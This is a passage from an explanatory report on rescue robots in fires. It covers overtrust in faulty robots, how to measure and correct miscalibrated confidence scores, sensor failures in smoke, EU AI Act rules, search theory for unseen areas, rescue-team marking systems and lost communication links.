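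Later work by a member of the same team had quite different results. Nayyar and Wagner (2020), in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, ran a virtual evacuation with 480 people online. Some saw the robot take a roundabout route to a meeting room before the emergency, and some also saw a crowd run the other way when the alarm went off. Among people whose robot led the way to an exit, these were the shares who followed it:

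| | Robot had made no mistake | Robot had made a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No crowd | 75% | 60% |
| Crowd running the other way | 45% | 12% |

When a series of stationary robots pointed the way instead, no more than 27% of people followed them in any condition. Mistakes did make these people less willing to follow the robots, and they were even less willing when other people went a different way.

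In earlier simulations, Robinette's team had also found that people did not trust a robot after it had made mistakes. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people may be more inclined to hand responsibility to a robot when they feel in real danger. If so, online studies would underestimate overtrust. But *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* reports that people in virtual reality chose exits much as people had in a matching physical building, and trusted the robot about as much. That supports using virtual experiments. However, virtual reality may feel more urgent than a browser game, and the comparison did not focus on robots that had already made mistakes.

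The Georgia Tech experiment shows that people can follow a faulty robot in an emergency, but it is poor evidence that they usually will. Participants in all these studies were members of the public looking for a way out, whereas an incident commander has training, a radio and other sources of information, and may well be more sceptical.

### Measuring decisions instead of trust

A rise in trust is an improvement only if people had trusted the robot too little. If a display had made Robinette's volunteers trust the faulty robot even more, that would have counted as an improvement on a questionnaire. Trust in Wang's faulty robot rose by almost two points although its camera was still broken. The explanation was worthwhile because people also made more correct decisions.

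Counting how often people agree with a robot isn't enough either. Suppose a robot makes 20 recommendations, of which 14 are right and 6 are wrong, and that anyone who rejects a wrong one then makes the right choice. Three operators might respond like this:

| Operator | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Agreement with robot | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 | 100% | 70% |
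| Accepts 14 at random | 10 of 14 | 2 of 6 | 70% | 60% |
| Spots every mistake | 14 of 14 | 6 of 6 | 70% | 100% |

Wolff used "reliance" more broadly than Meyer did, and treated agreement of about 70% as properly calibrated because the robot was right 70% of the time. But the second and third operators both agree at that rate, and the second makes worse decisions than someone who accepts everything.

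A useful test has to report both the share of right advice that people follow and the share of wrong advice that they reject. When most of the advice is right, people can have high total accuracy even if they accept much of the wrong advice.

Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) found this in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*. They asked 57 people to check 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. The software had judged 14 of the alerts correctly. Some people saw only the software's verdict, some had a dashboard of explanations, and others could ask a language model about the alert. The researchers recorded people's decisions before and after they used these aids.

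| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Switched to the software's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when they were right and the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Both kinds of explanation made people more accurate. But when the software disagreed with them, people with the language model gave up nearly nine in ten of their correct answers. Their accuracy still rose because the software was usually right. If the software became less accurate, as a robot's might in thick smoke, deferring to it this often would lead to many more mistakes.

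### Always, or only when it matters?

Some researchers favour showing confidence all the time, as McGuirl and Sarter did, while others would show it only when there is a reason to. Okamura and Yamada propose in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* that software should detect when a person trusts a machine too much or too little, and only then prompt them to reconsider. In related work, they found that people adjusted their trust better with such prompts than without them.

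Commanders have good reasons to want fewer numbers. Each one takes radio time and attention, and the students given accurate labels gained nothing overall from them. Nayyar (2020), in a paper on robots that explain themselves, points out that emergency staff learn to avoid conversation during an evacuation because it slows people down. Professional pilots interviewed for *Resilience Through Appropriation* said they would not blindly trust software that helped them choose a diversion airport, but they also rejected the idea of having to work out how far to trust it while making the decision. Webb and Hunt suggest doing much of that work before the mission, by training people on what the robot can do and where it may fail.

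The difficulty is that a robot usually can't tell when its confidence would change the decision. The earlier rule for checking an alarm implies a break-even point:

break-even confidence = cost of a wasted check ÷ (value of finding a person + cost of a wasted check)

If finding a person is worth nine times as much as avoiding a wasted check, the commander should send a crew whenever the chance that someone is there is above 10%, so reports of 60% and 90% lead to the same decision. If the stairs then catch fire, avoiding a wasted check might become worth twice as much as finding a person. The threshold would rise to 67%, and the commander should send a crew at 90% but not at 60%. The robot's finding hasn't changed, and the robot may have no information about the stairs.

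Okamura and Yamada's approach has a similar problem in a fire. Software needs to observe several of a person's decisions to judge whether they trust a robot too much, and a commander may make only two or three based on the robot's reports. The approach could work better for an operator who reviews dozens of images.

A fixed rule therefore seems safer than letting the robot decide when to mention its confidence. The operator's screen should always show the confidence figure, since it takes up little space and the operator can check the picture. The commander should hear it with any finding that could send a crew into danger or end a search, but not with routine messages such as "entering stairwell". The rule also lets the command post notice when someone has left the figure out of a casualty report, and ask for it. If robots gave the figure only when they judged it useful, a missing figure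 could mean either that the robot was highly confident or that the figure was lost when the message was passed on.

No experiment has compared these rules using working fire commanders as participants. Including the figure is also justified only if it is lower when the robot is wrong, as it was in Wang's simulation. If a robot remains 90% confident when smoke makes it mistake radiators for casualties, its figures will be no more useful to the commander than Wolff's random ones.

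## Are a robot's confidence figures accurate in smoke, dust and rubble?

Nobody can count on a robot's confidence figures being accurate in these conditions without testing the robot in similar ones. In a recent test, a terrain model for rescue robots was right about 58% of the time, while its confidence averaged about 98%. It was this overconfident even in an arena where no smoke or dust was reported.

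### Where the figure comes from

The detector that gave the warm shape a score of 0.6 would normally be a neural network, a program whose internal numbers adjust during training until its answers fit a set of labelled images. The network computes a raw score for each possible label. A formula called softmax then turns the raw scores into fractions that add up to 1:

fraction for a label = e^(its raw score) ÷ sum of e^(raw score) over all labels

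Raw scores of 2 for "person", 1 for "radiator" and 0 for "other" become 67%, 24% and 9%. (Many detectors use a similar formula that treats each label separately.)

The network's confidence figures are fractions that add up to 1 however often it is wrong, so they can look like probabilities without being accurate. Training also tends to make the highest figure too high. It keeps raising the right label's score on the training images even after that label comes first, so confidence ends up near 100% on familiar images and often stays there on new ones.

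The same score can therefore mean different things in different models. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, tested two small public detectors on 4,306 images. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the first missed 17.3% of the images that showed fire or smoke, and the second missed 8.4%. A fire service that switched from the second detector to the first at the same threshold would about double its misses, with no sign of the change on the screen.

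A robot's "confidence" figure isn't always an estimate of how likely it is to be right. Dimša, Grouev and colleagues (2026), in *PA-SaR*, simulate rescue robots that store a confidence value for each square of the map. The value rises when a robot scans the square and falls by a fixed amount at each step when it doesn't. It shows how good and how recent the robot's view was, so an operator would be mistaken to read 0.6 as a 60% chance of being right.

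### Measuring the gap

Researchers usually summarise calibration as expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort a model's findings into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that proved right. Then they average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (findings in group ÷ all findings) × |share right − average confidence|

Here is an invented detector with 100 findings:

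| Findings | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Gap × group's share of findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 30 | 80% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 95% | 75% | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The last column adds up to an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.18, where zero is perfect calibration. This means the detector's confidence differs from its accuracy by an average of 18 percentage points.

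A low ECE doesn't make a detector useful. If 60% of warm shapes were people, a detector that gave every shape a 60% chance of being a person would have an ECE of zero, but it couldn't help anyone tell people from radiators. ECE also ignores any part of the scene where the model gives no answer.

### From a simulated arena to a real one

Developers often train or test rescue robots in simulation. Conditions in real buildings differ from those in which the robots' models were trained or tested, and this difference is called a shift. In *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues (2026) measured how this shift affected two models from a search-and-rescue system, using computer-generated images of a disaster arena and then photographs of a physical version of the same arena.

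The first model sorts small squares of the image into ground, grass, gravel or wood. The second outlines surfaces and objects and has nine labels, including "victim". It leaves a pixel blank when no label passes its threshold, so the researchers also recorded the share of the image it labelled.

| | Simulated images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| First model: accuracy | 60.4% | 58.1% |
| First model: calibration error | 0.385 | 0.403 |
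| Second model: labelled share | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| Second model: accuracy where scored | 54.0% | 98.5% |
| Second model: calibration error | 0.448 | 0.035 |

Because the first model was consistently overconfident, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error, which comes to about 99% in simulation and 98% on the photographs. The rise in calibration error from 0.385 to 0.403 may be due to chance. When the researchers allowed for the similarity between squares cut from the same photograph, the plausible range for the change ran from −0.022 to +0.059. It is clearer that the model was already badly calibrated in simulation, before any shift.

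The second model labelled only 1% of the pixels in the photographs, so its 98.5% accuracy is less of an improvement than it seems. The researchers calculated that figure from even fewer pixels, about 0.3% of the total, because they could score only the labelled pixels that were really grass, gravel or wood. An operator would see a few correct patches of colour and might assume that the software had found nothing of interest in the rest of the photograph. Lowering the threshold would hardly have helped, since it was already 0.001.

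The labelled share could not have reached 100%, because the arena contained plain ground and the second model has no label for it. But this was also true in simulation, so it probably doesn't explain the drop from 6% to 1%. The study used one arena, with 52 simulated and 72 real test images, so these errors may be quite different in size elsewhere.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

One way to try to correct a network's confidence scores is to rescale them without changing the network itself. Engineers compare the network's confidence with its accuracy on labelled images that were not used in training, and fit a correction. They then apply the same correction to its scores on new images.

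Temperature scaling divides every raw score by a single number, T, before the softmax. A T above 1 brings the fractions closer together. With T = 2, the earlier 67%, 24% and 9% become about 51%, 31% and 19%, so "person" still comes first but with less confidence. Another method, isotonic regression, replaces each score with the share of predictions with similar scores that proved right, and never gives a higher score a lower probability.

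Argüello Ron and colleagues fitted these corrections on simulated images and tested them on the photographs. Isotonic regression cut the first model's calibration error from 0.403 to 0.071, and temperature scaling did about as well. Isotonic regression also raised accuracy from 58% to 67%, because it corrects each label's confidence separately and can change which label ranks highest. The corrections presumably worked on the photographs because the model was overconfident by a similar amount on both sets of images.

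Temperature scaling raised the second model's calibration error on the photographs 18-fold, from 0.035 to 0.642. The model had been far too confident in simulation, so the correction lowered its confidence sharply. On the photographs, 98.5% of its labels were right, but the same correction reduced its average confidence to about 34%.

That factor of 18 is a little misleading, because the original 0.035 covered only a small part of each picture and no rescaling could have filled in the blank 99%. Still, the result is a good reason to check a correction on real images before trusting it. For a fire, that requires labelled images taken in smoke, but existing collections rarely include even burned objects.

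### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction doesn't try to make each score accurate. It controls how often the final answer leaves out the truth. Sandireddy used it to set alarm thresholds for the two fire detectors. To miss no more than 5% of images with fire or smoke, the steps are:

1. Collect images that contain fire or smoke, say 99 of them, and run the detector on each.
2. Sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest.
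3. Set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score, since 5% of (99 + 1) is 5.
4. Raise an alarm for any new image that scores at least that much.

If a new fire image comes from the same mix of conditions as the 99, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in a ranking with their scores, so the chance that it falls below the fifth-lowest of the 99 is at most 5%. This is true of any detector, though a poor one will give more false alarms.

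The thresholds were 0.277 for one detector and 0.420 for the other. Over 200 random splits of the images, the detectors missed slightly under 5% on average and raised false alarms on 2.3% and 1.4% of the images without fire or smoke. With a 1% target for misses, false alarms rose to 9.2% and 6.9%. Some fires were so small or faint that the detector drew no box around them, so no threshold could recover them.

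The 5% limit applies to all fire and smoke images together. The detectors missed 8% and 9% of the images that showed only smoke, and faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire. The limit also holds only if new images resemble those used for calibration. Sandireddy ensured this by randomly splitting a single collection, but a robot calibrated in clear corridors would see different images in a smoky one, and its real miss rate could be far above 5%.

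Conformal prediction can return a set of labels, such as "person or radiator", that contains the true label at a chosen rate, say 95%. A common version starts with labelled images. For each one, it adds up the model's confidence figures from the highest down until it reaches the true label, and records the total. It then finds a total at least as large as those recorded for 95% of the images. For a new image, it lists labels from the most likely down until their figures reach that total, so a longer list means more doubt. Researchers also use these sets to decide when a robot should ask for help.

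With the first terrain model, this standard version listed all five labels (four terrains and "background") for every square, so the list always included the correct label but gave no information. Shift didn't cause this, because the same thing happened on simulated images. The model put nearly 100% on one label whether or not it was right, so the recorded total was almost exactly 1 for 87% of the labelled squares. This raised the required total to 1 as well, and the method included every label to reach it.

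An adaptive version, which adjusts its target after each answer depending on whether the list contained the true label, did better. With a target of 95%, its lists contained the true label 95.7% of the time but averaged 4.2 of the five labels. Argüello Ron and colleagues suggest passing a square to a person whenever its list has more than one label. At that setting, the robot would pass on at least four in five squares. The method also needs to be given the true label after each answer, and usually nobody in a burning building can supply it.

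### What smoke, dust and heat do to the sensors

Smoke lowers the contrast of camera images, but it affects lidar most, according to the review *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025). Lidar measures distances by timing the echoes of laser pulses. Smoke weakens the pulses and reflects some of them back early, so the lidar can miss a wall or record a surface that isn't there.

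Many robots also use lidar to keep track of their own position. Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over*, drove a ground robot through tunnels in clear air and in dense artificial smoke. In one smoky run, the position computed from lidar was typically about 18 kilometres from the one their own system gave. In another, the lidar updates stopped and the position went out of date. An 18-kilometre error would be obvious, but an error of ten metres could put a casualty in the wrong flat, even if the "person" score was well calibrated. Dimša and colleagues, by contrast, assume that their simulated robots always know exactly where they are.

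Mukherjee and colleagues trained a monitoring program on lidar data from a clear run. The program switches the robot to radar when new data no longer fit the normal pattern or when no scan has arrived for 1.5 seconds. In the first smoky run, it switched after 78 seconds, 52 seconds before the lidar data went stale. The researchers made only four runs, and they couldn't measure how accurate the radar positions were because they had no independent record of the robot's path. Still, the message "lidar unreliable, using radar" may be more useful to an operator than a confidence figure computed from bad data.

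An outdoor smoke test in *AF-RLIO* (2025) had similar results. A lidar-based program failed as soon as it encountered smoke, while programs that used radar tracked the robot's position fairly well. Of the four programs compared, three had position errors of 0.55 to 0.67 metres and the fourth had one of 12.8 metres.

In dust, one lidar pulse can produce several echoes, and *Autoware in Construction* (2026) reports that the strongest often comes from dense dust nearby. A lidar that keeps only the strongest echo may therefore show mostly dust. When the researchers kept the last echo instead, a mannequin and traffic cones behind the dust stood out clearly. Filtering out weak echoes also removed much of the dust, but in thicker dust the echo from a person might be weak enough for the filter to remove too.

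*SmokeSeer* (2025) explains that cooled smoke is largely transparent to thermal cameras, but that very hot smoke close to a fire can itself appear as a source of heat. A thermal victim detector may therefore become less reliable as the robot approaches the flames. Even without smoke, finding people in thermal images is hard. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026), a standard detector found 54.5% of the people in drone recordings that it hadn't seen in training. Its threshold was set for 0.1 false alarms per frame, but it produced 0.14, so even a change of recording can make a threshold less accurate.

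None of these sensor studies measured whether a detector's confidence fell as smoke thickened. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by filming a heated mannequin and a radiator through steadily thickening smoke and checking whether the detector's confidence falls as fast as its accuracy.

### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their life. Article 13 requires them to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to understand their output and use it properly, according to the European Commission's *Article 13* page. The text of *Article 13* also requires the instructions to state the level of accuracy that the supplier tested and the metrics used to measure it.

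A supplier might try to satisfy that by citing the second model's 98.5% without disclosing that the model labelled 1% of the picture. Argüello Ron and colleagues argue that the two articles can work in practice only if suppliers disclose calibration and the share of the picture labelled, alongside accuracy. This is their interpretation, since neither article names those measures.

It is also unclear how many rescue robots these articles will cover. A system can be high-risk because it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws or a safety component of one. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed this route for machinery, which would include most ground robots. Articles 13 and 15 no longer apply to such machines directly, but the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French workplace-safety body, notes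 that no harmonised AI standards exist under that regulation yet, although its general safety requirements still apply.

The July amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. The definition now excludes software that only assists users in ways unrelated to safety, but includes software whose failure would endanger people. A supplier could argue that a victim detector only assists the operator, but a fire service could reply that a casualty it misses may die. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of what counts as high-risk, but they were published in May, before the amendment.

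A system can also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III of the Act lists such uses, including setting priorities for dispatching firefighters and other emergency services. Software that ranked casualties for rescue might qualify, but software that only outlined warm shapes probably wouldn't. For the uses on this list, Articles 13 and 15 apply from 2 December 2027. Systems already in service by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities, such as most fire brigades, must comply by 2 August 2030. A brigade that wants calibration error and labelled share measured in smoke before then will probably have to require it in the purchase contract.

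## How should a robot report what it has not seen?

A robot should report how well and when it searched each place, and which places it didn't search. It shouldn't call a place clear just because it found nobody there.

A robot that reports a room "clear" may have searched it well and found it empty, looked through smoke so thick that it would probably have missed anyone inside, or driven past a closed door. A commander who hears "second floor clear" can't tell which. *USAR Team Marking System and Signalling*, from the United Nations' search and rescue advisory group (INSARAG), sets a stricter rule for international rescue teams, which may leave a "Clear" mark only if they can search the whole site quickly or have strong evidence that no live rescue is possible.

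### Measuring a search that finds nothing

Search theory is the mathematics of looking for something whose position is unknown. It began in the Second World War, when Bernard Koopman and others in a US Navy research group worked out how best to find submarines. The US Coast Guard applied it to rescues at sea in the 1950s, but land searchers were slower to adopt it. Cooper, Frost and Robe (2003), in *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory*, found that land searchers used some of the theory's terms but had never based their methods on it.

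Search theory uses two main probabilities. The probability of area is the chance that the missing person is in a given place. Planners estimate it from the last sighting, the terrain and how similar people have behaved, so it depends largely on judgement. The probability of detection is the chance that a search of that place finds the person if they are there. Multiplying the two gives the chance that the search succeeds.

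To calculate the probability of detection, planners need to know how easily a searcher spots the target. Suppose a team walks through a wood where someone has scattered dummies. The team spots most of the dummies near its path and fewer of those further away. The effective sweep width is the width of a strip along the path, chosen so that the team misses as many dummies inside the strip as it spots outside. The team therefore finds as many as if it had spotted every dummy inside the strip and none beyond it. The calculation is then:

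C = (sweep width × distance travelled) ÷ area searched

probability of detection = 1 − e^(−C)

Suppose a robot drives 10 metres around a room of 25 square metres with a sweep width of 3 metres. It has effectively swept 30 square metres, so C is 1.2 and the probability of detection is 70%. If smoke narrows the sweep width to just under 1.1 metres, C falls to 0.43 and the probability of detection falls to 35%.

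The exponential comes from treating a search as many small, randomly placed looks. If each of n looks covers a fraction C/n of the area, the chance that they all miss the person is (1 − C/n)^n, which approaches e^(−C) as n grows. Because some looks overlap and leave gaps elsewhere, a search with C = 1 has only a 63% chance of detection, and doubling the effort raises that to 86%.

Nobody can measure sweep width during a search, so it has to come from experiments with hidden objects. *Use of the Visual Range of Detection to Estimate Effective Sweep Width* (Chiacchia, Frost and colleagues, 2014) compared ten such experiments in North America and found a strong link between sweep width and the distance at which searchers can see the object. Planners can therefore use that distance to estimate sweep width more quickly. Similar figures for robots in smoke-filled rooms don't seem to exist yet.

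### What "nothing found" does to the odds

Suppose there is a 40% chance that the missing person is in a certain room, and a robot with a 70% probability of detection searches it and finds nobody. In 100 such searches, the person would be in the room 40 times, and the robot would find them 28 times and miss them 12 times. It would find nobody in 72 searches, and in 12 of those the person would be there. The chance that the person is in the room has therefore fallen from 40% to 12 in 72, or about 17%. In general:

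new chance = old chance × (1 − probability of detection) ÷ (1 − old chance × probability of detection)

If smoke halves the probability of detection to 35%, the robot finds nobody in 86 searches, and in 26 of those it has missed the person. The chance that the person is there after a search finds nobody therefore falls only to about 30%.

This can change which room a crew should search next. Suppose the person is in one of four rooms, with a 40% chance of being in room A and a 20% chance of being in each of the others, and the robot has found nobody in A.

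| | Before the search | After a 70% search | After a 35% search | If "clear" meant certainly empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 40% | 17% | 30% | 0% |
| Rooms B, C and D, each | 20% | 28% | 23% | 33% |

After the 70% search, the robot should move on to another room. After the 35% search, room A is still the most likely place. If smoke fills all four rooms equally, searching A again has about an 11% chance of success, compared with 8% for any other room. But if the other rooms are free of smoke and the robot's probability of detection there is 70%, its chance of success in each is 16%, so it should search them first and leave A for a crew or until the smoke thins. A commander who heard only "room A clear" would have no reason to send anyone back.

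The case for searching A again assumes that, if the person is there, the second search is as likely to find them as the first was. But if the person is lying behind a sofa, a second look from the same doorway will miss them too, so the robot should look from somewhere else.

The result also depends on the first estimate of 40%, which may be wrong. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) proves that a search plan based on a planner's own estimates will find a target that stays put as search time approaches infinity, but a fire leaves little time to search. A robot also usually doesn't know what a neighbour has told the commander about where the missing person sleeps. It would therefore be better for the robot to send its probability of detection for each room, and for software at the command post to combine it with the commander's estimates.

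### How a robot can estimate its own probability of detection

A robot can estimate its probability of detection more finely than a walking team can, because it records where its camera pointed at every moment. *Comparison of Innovative Strategies for the Coverage Problem* (2025), a paper on underwater robots, uses a version of Koopman's formula in which the detection rate depends on where the searcher and the target are. A rescue robot could add up the detection rate for each patch of floor while the patch was in view, and use the total as C.

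Suppose the rate is 0.5 per second in clear air at three metres. A patch that stays in view for two seconds has a C of 1 and a 63% probability of detection. If the robot drives twice as fast, the patch is in view for one second and the probability drops to 39%. If smoke cuts the rate to 0.1 per second, the probability over two seconds is only 18%. The probability is zero for a patch behind a sofa and for any part of the picture that the perception model leaves blank. For the terrain model that labelled 1% of pixels, that would be nearly the whole picture.

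Several recent drone systems include parts of this calculation:

- **Speed:** *Take Me Home, Wi-Fi Drone* (2026) describes a drone that finds missing people by getting their phones to connect to it. If the drone flies past too quickly, a phone may not connect in time. At 2 metres a second, it found all five phones hidden in a 400-metre square within 13.5 minutes. Five phones are too few to establish its probability of detection, since a system that finds only 55% of phones would still find all five about one time in twenty.
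- **Travel time:** *From Forecast to Action* (2025) plans how drones should recover floating instruments at sea. A drone that has to fly further has less time to search when it arrives, so the software gives it a smaller search radius and a lower probability of detection.
- **Visibility:** Gagnon Souleiman and Beltrame (2026), in *Terrain-Aware Thompson Sampling for Multi-Drone Search and Rescue*, simulated teams of 5 to 20 drones looking for a lost person, using three real cases from Yosemite. When a drone sees nobody in a 30-metre square, the software gives that result less weight if trees cover more of the square. The weight is 1 on open ground and 0.40 under 90% tree cover, so the drones are more likely to return to wooded squares.

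In the Yosemite simulations, the drones found the person in about 87% of trials in the smaller search area, even though the square that held the person had a detection weight of only about 0.40. If that weight were an independent 40% chance of detection on each pass, it would take four passes over that square to reach 87%, so repeat passes evidently matter. The weights aren't measured probabilities, however. Gagnon Souleiman and Beltrame limited how far tree cover could lower them, partly because the drones would otherwise have clustered in the woods. That is reasonable for steering drones, but an operator shouldn't read a weight of 0.40 as a 40% chance that the drone would have seen a person there.

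In their work on vehicles hidden around corners, Xu and Sankar degraded a camera's images in stages and measured its miss rate at each stage. Their software used that rate to decide how much weight to give the camera's failure to detect a vehicle. As the miss rate approached 100%, that weight fell almost to zero. The smoke test with a heated mannequin could provide miss rates for a rescue robot, as long as the testers counted every miss.

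A robot's map can easily make an unseen area look empty. In the rescue simulation by Dimša and colleagues, every square starts out on the robot's map as passable, free of fire and without a victim. Only separate records show whether the robot has observed the square and how good its view was. The quality of a view falls with distance, to about a third of its full value at half the sensor's range and 1% at the edge. An operator who saw only the victim map could not tell an unvisited room from an empty one. A safer display would leave unvisited rooms blank or hatched and shade the others by probability of detection.

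### The marks that human teams leave

Rescue teams face a similar problem, and they use spray paint to show the next team whether anyone has already searched a collapsed building. American teams paint a single slash beside the entrance when they go in, with their name and the date and time. Iowa VOAD's *SAR Marking a Building* (2022) explains that the slash alone means a search is still under way. The team adds a second slash when it finishes, making an X. The Kansas State Fire Marshal's *Search and Rescue Markings & Emergency Signals* lists what goes in the four spaces of the X: the team and its entry time on the left, the completion time at the top, hazards on the right, and the numbers of living and dead at the bottom.

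FEMA (2006), the US federal disaster agency, also gives its urban search teams a mark for a search they break off. Its field guide tells them to put a filled circle on the middle of the slash, write the time they stopped, and list the floors and quarters of floors they searched. One example is "F 1-4" and "F 5 Q A/B", for floors one to four and two quarters of the fifth. If the team never got inside, it writes "No Entry". The U.S. Coast Guard's *Catastrophic Incident*, a guide for large disasters, describes the older United Nations mark. Teams paint a square when they start and a circle around it when they finish, and write the number of people still missing underneath. The guide gives no separate mark for stopping early.

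American teams now also record searches on a shared digital map called SARCOP. They used it in more than 100,000 searches after Hurricane Helene in 2024, according to HSToday's *SARCOP platform delivers real time data to aid emergency managers*. In some ways, the map records less than the painted marks. NAPSG's *SARCOP v10 Data Dictionary* (2025) defines "Searched Per ROE" as a search "of any type" that followed the teams' orders and found nobody. By default, the map marks such a place as needing no follow-up. Teams can mark larger worksites as needing more work, but the list of search results has no entry for a search that a team broke off.

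The system distinguishes kinds of search in the record of each team's route. A hasty search is a fast pass through an area, and a primary search is a quick search of the buildings most likely to contain victims. A "secondary low coverage" search covers every room and void, and in a "high coverage" search, teams also remove the collapsed debris. The Kansas State Fire Marshal's *GPS Symbols* ranks reconnaissance below all of these and labels it "not search". By these definitions, a robot that only maps a corridor has done reconnaissance, and one that also looks for people has done a hasty search at best.

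A robot could copy the paint marks almost directly. It would send the equivalent of a slash when it enters a floor, a filled circle if it stops early and an X only when it has finished, each with a time. For the second floor in the invented fire, the record might be "stopped 14:26, corridor searched, three rooms no entry". The marks don't include a probability of detection, presumably because a tired team could only guess at one. A robot could add that probability for each room if someone has tested how it performs in similar smoke.

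### Lost links and old maps

If an operator hears nothing from a robot for two minutes, the robot may have found nothing, or it may have lost its radio link, broken down or burned. These cases look the same on a screen that shows only detections. A video feed that freezes on an empty corridor is worse, because the operator can mistake it for live video.

As with the single slash, a search is incomplete until the robot reports that it has finished. The command post should count everything after the last message as unsearched, even though the robot may have carried on. If the link returns, the command post can add any stored results the robot sends. Concrete and steel often block radio, as they probably did for the indoor drone at the German chemical plant, so silence alone isn't strong evidence of danger. It is more worrying if the last messages showed the temperature rising quickly.

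Engineers usually detect a lost link with a heartbeat, a short message that a machine sends at fixed intervals even when it has nothing else to report. If a robot sends one every five seconds and the operator's screen shows a warning after three missed beats, the operator will know within about 15 seconds. A shorter limit would give faster warnings but also more false alarms. The heartbeat should include the time of the latest reading from each sensor, because a robot's radio may keep working after its camera has failed.

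Much of the research avoids this problem. Gagnon Souleiman and Beltrame assume that their drones never lose contact with one another, so their simulations can't show what happens when one drone doesn't know which squares the others have searched.

Information can also arrive late. Suppose a robot photographs a passable staircase at 14:22, loses its link and reconnects at 14:30. If the display stamps the picture with its time of arrival, the commander will take an eight-minute-old picture as current. Every finding therefore needs its time of observation, taken from synchronized clocks, and the screen should also show how old the finding is. CRASAR/FSU's *Search and Rescue Common Operating Platform*, a set of slides about SARCOP, includes tracking the last known location of personnel. The display could do the same for robots, turning a robot's icon grey when contact stops and labelling it "last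 heard 14:22, 8 minutes ago".

On Dimša and colleagues' maps, confidence falls at the same rate for a wall as for a fire, although the fire is likely to change much sooner. A display could instead fade each kind of information at its own rate.

People also move. In *Dynamic UAV-based search operations using probabilistic diffusion modeling*, Angelis and Boukas (2026) study searches for people who have fallen overboard, in which the search area keeps growing as the person drifts. If someone could have moved in any direction at a steady speed, doubling the delay quadruples the possible area. Angelis and Boukas report that search methods designed for an expanding area succeed more than 80% of the time, even when the drone starts 20 minutes late.

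A finding of "nobody here" becomes out of date for the same reason. Police officers in Virginia told Zhou and colleagues that teams may have to search areas again because the missing person is still walking. In the example with four rooms, the chance that the person was in room A was 17% after the good search. Suppose there is a 10% chance each minute that the person moves to one of the other rooms at random. After ten minutes, the chance for room A rises to 23%, close to the 25% it would be with no information. If the person is trapped under a beam, the original finding stays reliable much longer.

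### Too many gaps to list

A fair objection is that a robot always has gaps to report. It hasn't looked under the bed, behind the curtain or inside the cupboard, and a list of 30 such places would make it easy to miss the one casualty it did find. Updates from human teams already strained the Virginia officers, and a fleet of robots could send far more.

But the robot doesn't need to give every gap the same prominence. Software can rank gaps by how much a check is likely to achieve:

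value of checking a gap = chance the person is there × probability of detection of the check ÷ time it takes

Suppose a crew has a 90% chance of finding the person if it searches the right place. An unopened bedroom with a 30% chance of holding the person takes two minutes to search, so searching it adds 13.5 percentage points a minute to the chance of finding them. A smoky living room with a 16% chance takes four minutes and adds 3.6 points a minute. A cupboard with a 1% chance takes one minute and adds 0.9. The operator should radio the commander about the bedroom and leave the others on the screen. If the robot can open the cupboard itself, it should do that instead of reporting it. If a crew is already on its way to search the whole floor by hand, none of these gaps would change the plan, so the operator doesn't need to radio any of them.

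Ranking the gaps is less useful when the commander is deciding whether to end a search or withdraw. Twelve gaps, each with a 2% chance of containing the missing person, would all rank low, but together they leave a 24% chance that the person is still on that floor. The commander therefore needs the total probability as well as the largest gap.

The ranking is also only as accurate as the estimates behind it. The software might put the cupboard last because it has no information that a frightened child often hides there. The full list should therefore stay on the operator's map, so that someone who has spoken to the family can move the cupboard to the top.

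## When should a robot say it has reached its limits and ask for help?

A robot should ask for help when a person is likely to improve the result enough to justify the interruption. Being unsure isn't enough on its own, because a person may not be able to solve the problem any better. If nobody can help, the robot should still report that it can't go on.

To apply this, the robot needs an estimate of how likely it is to succeed alone. The operators at the German chemical plant rehearsed, but there is no time for that in a fire, so the robot's software has to produce the estimate before the task starts and update it as conditions change.

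### Judging a task before it starts

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) lists five things a robot could use to estimate its ability to do a task: the outcomes it expects, the quality of its planning method, how well its model matches the world, whether it has interpreted the order as the user meant it, and its record on similar tasks. The paper gives detailed calculations only for the first two.

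The calculation of expected outcomes relies on simulation. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested it with 155 people online. Each participant had to get a simulated robot across a mostly hidden map with obstacles, debris and craters. They could steer it by hand, let it drive itself or abort the task.

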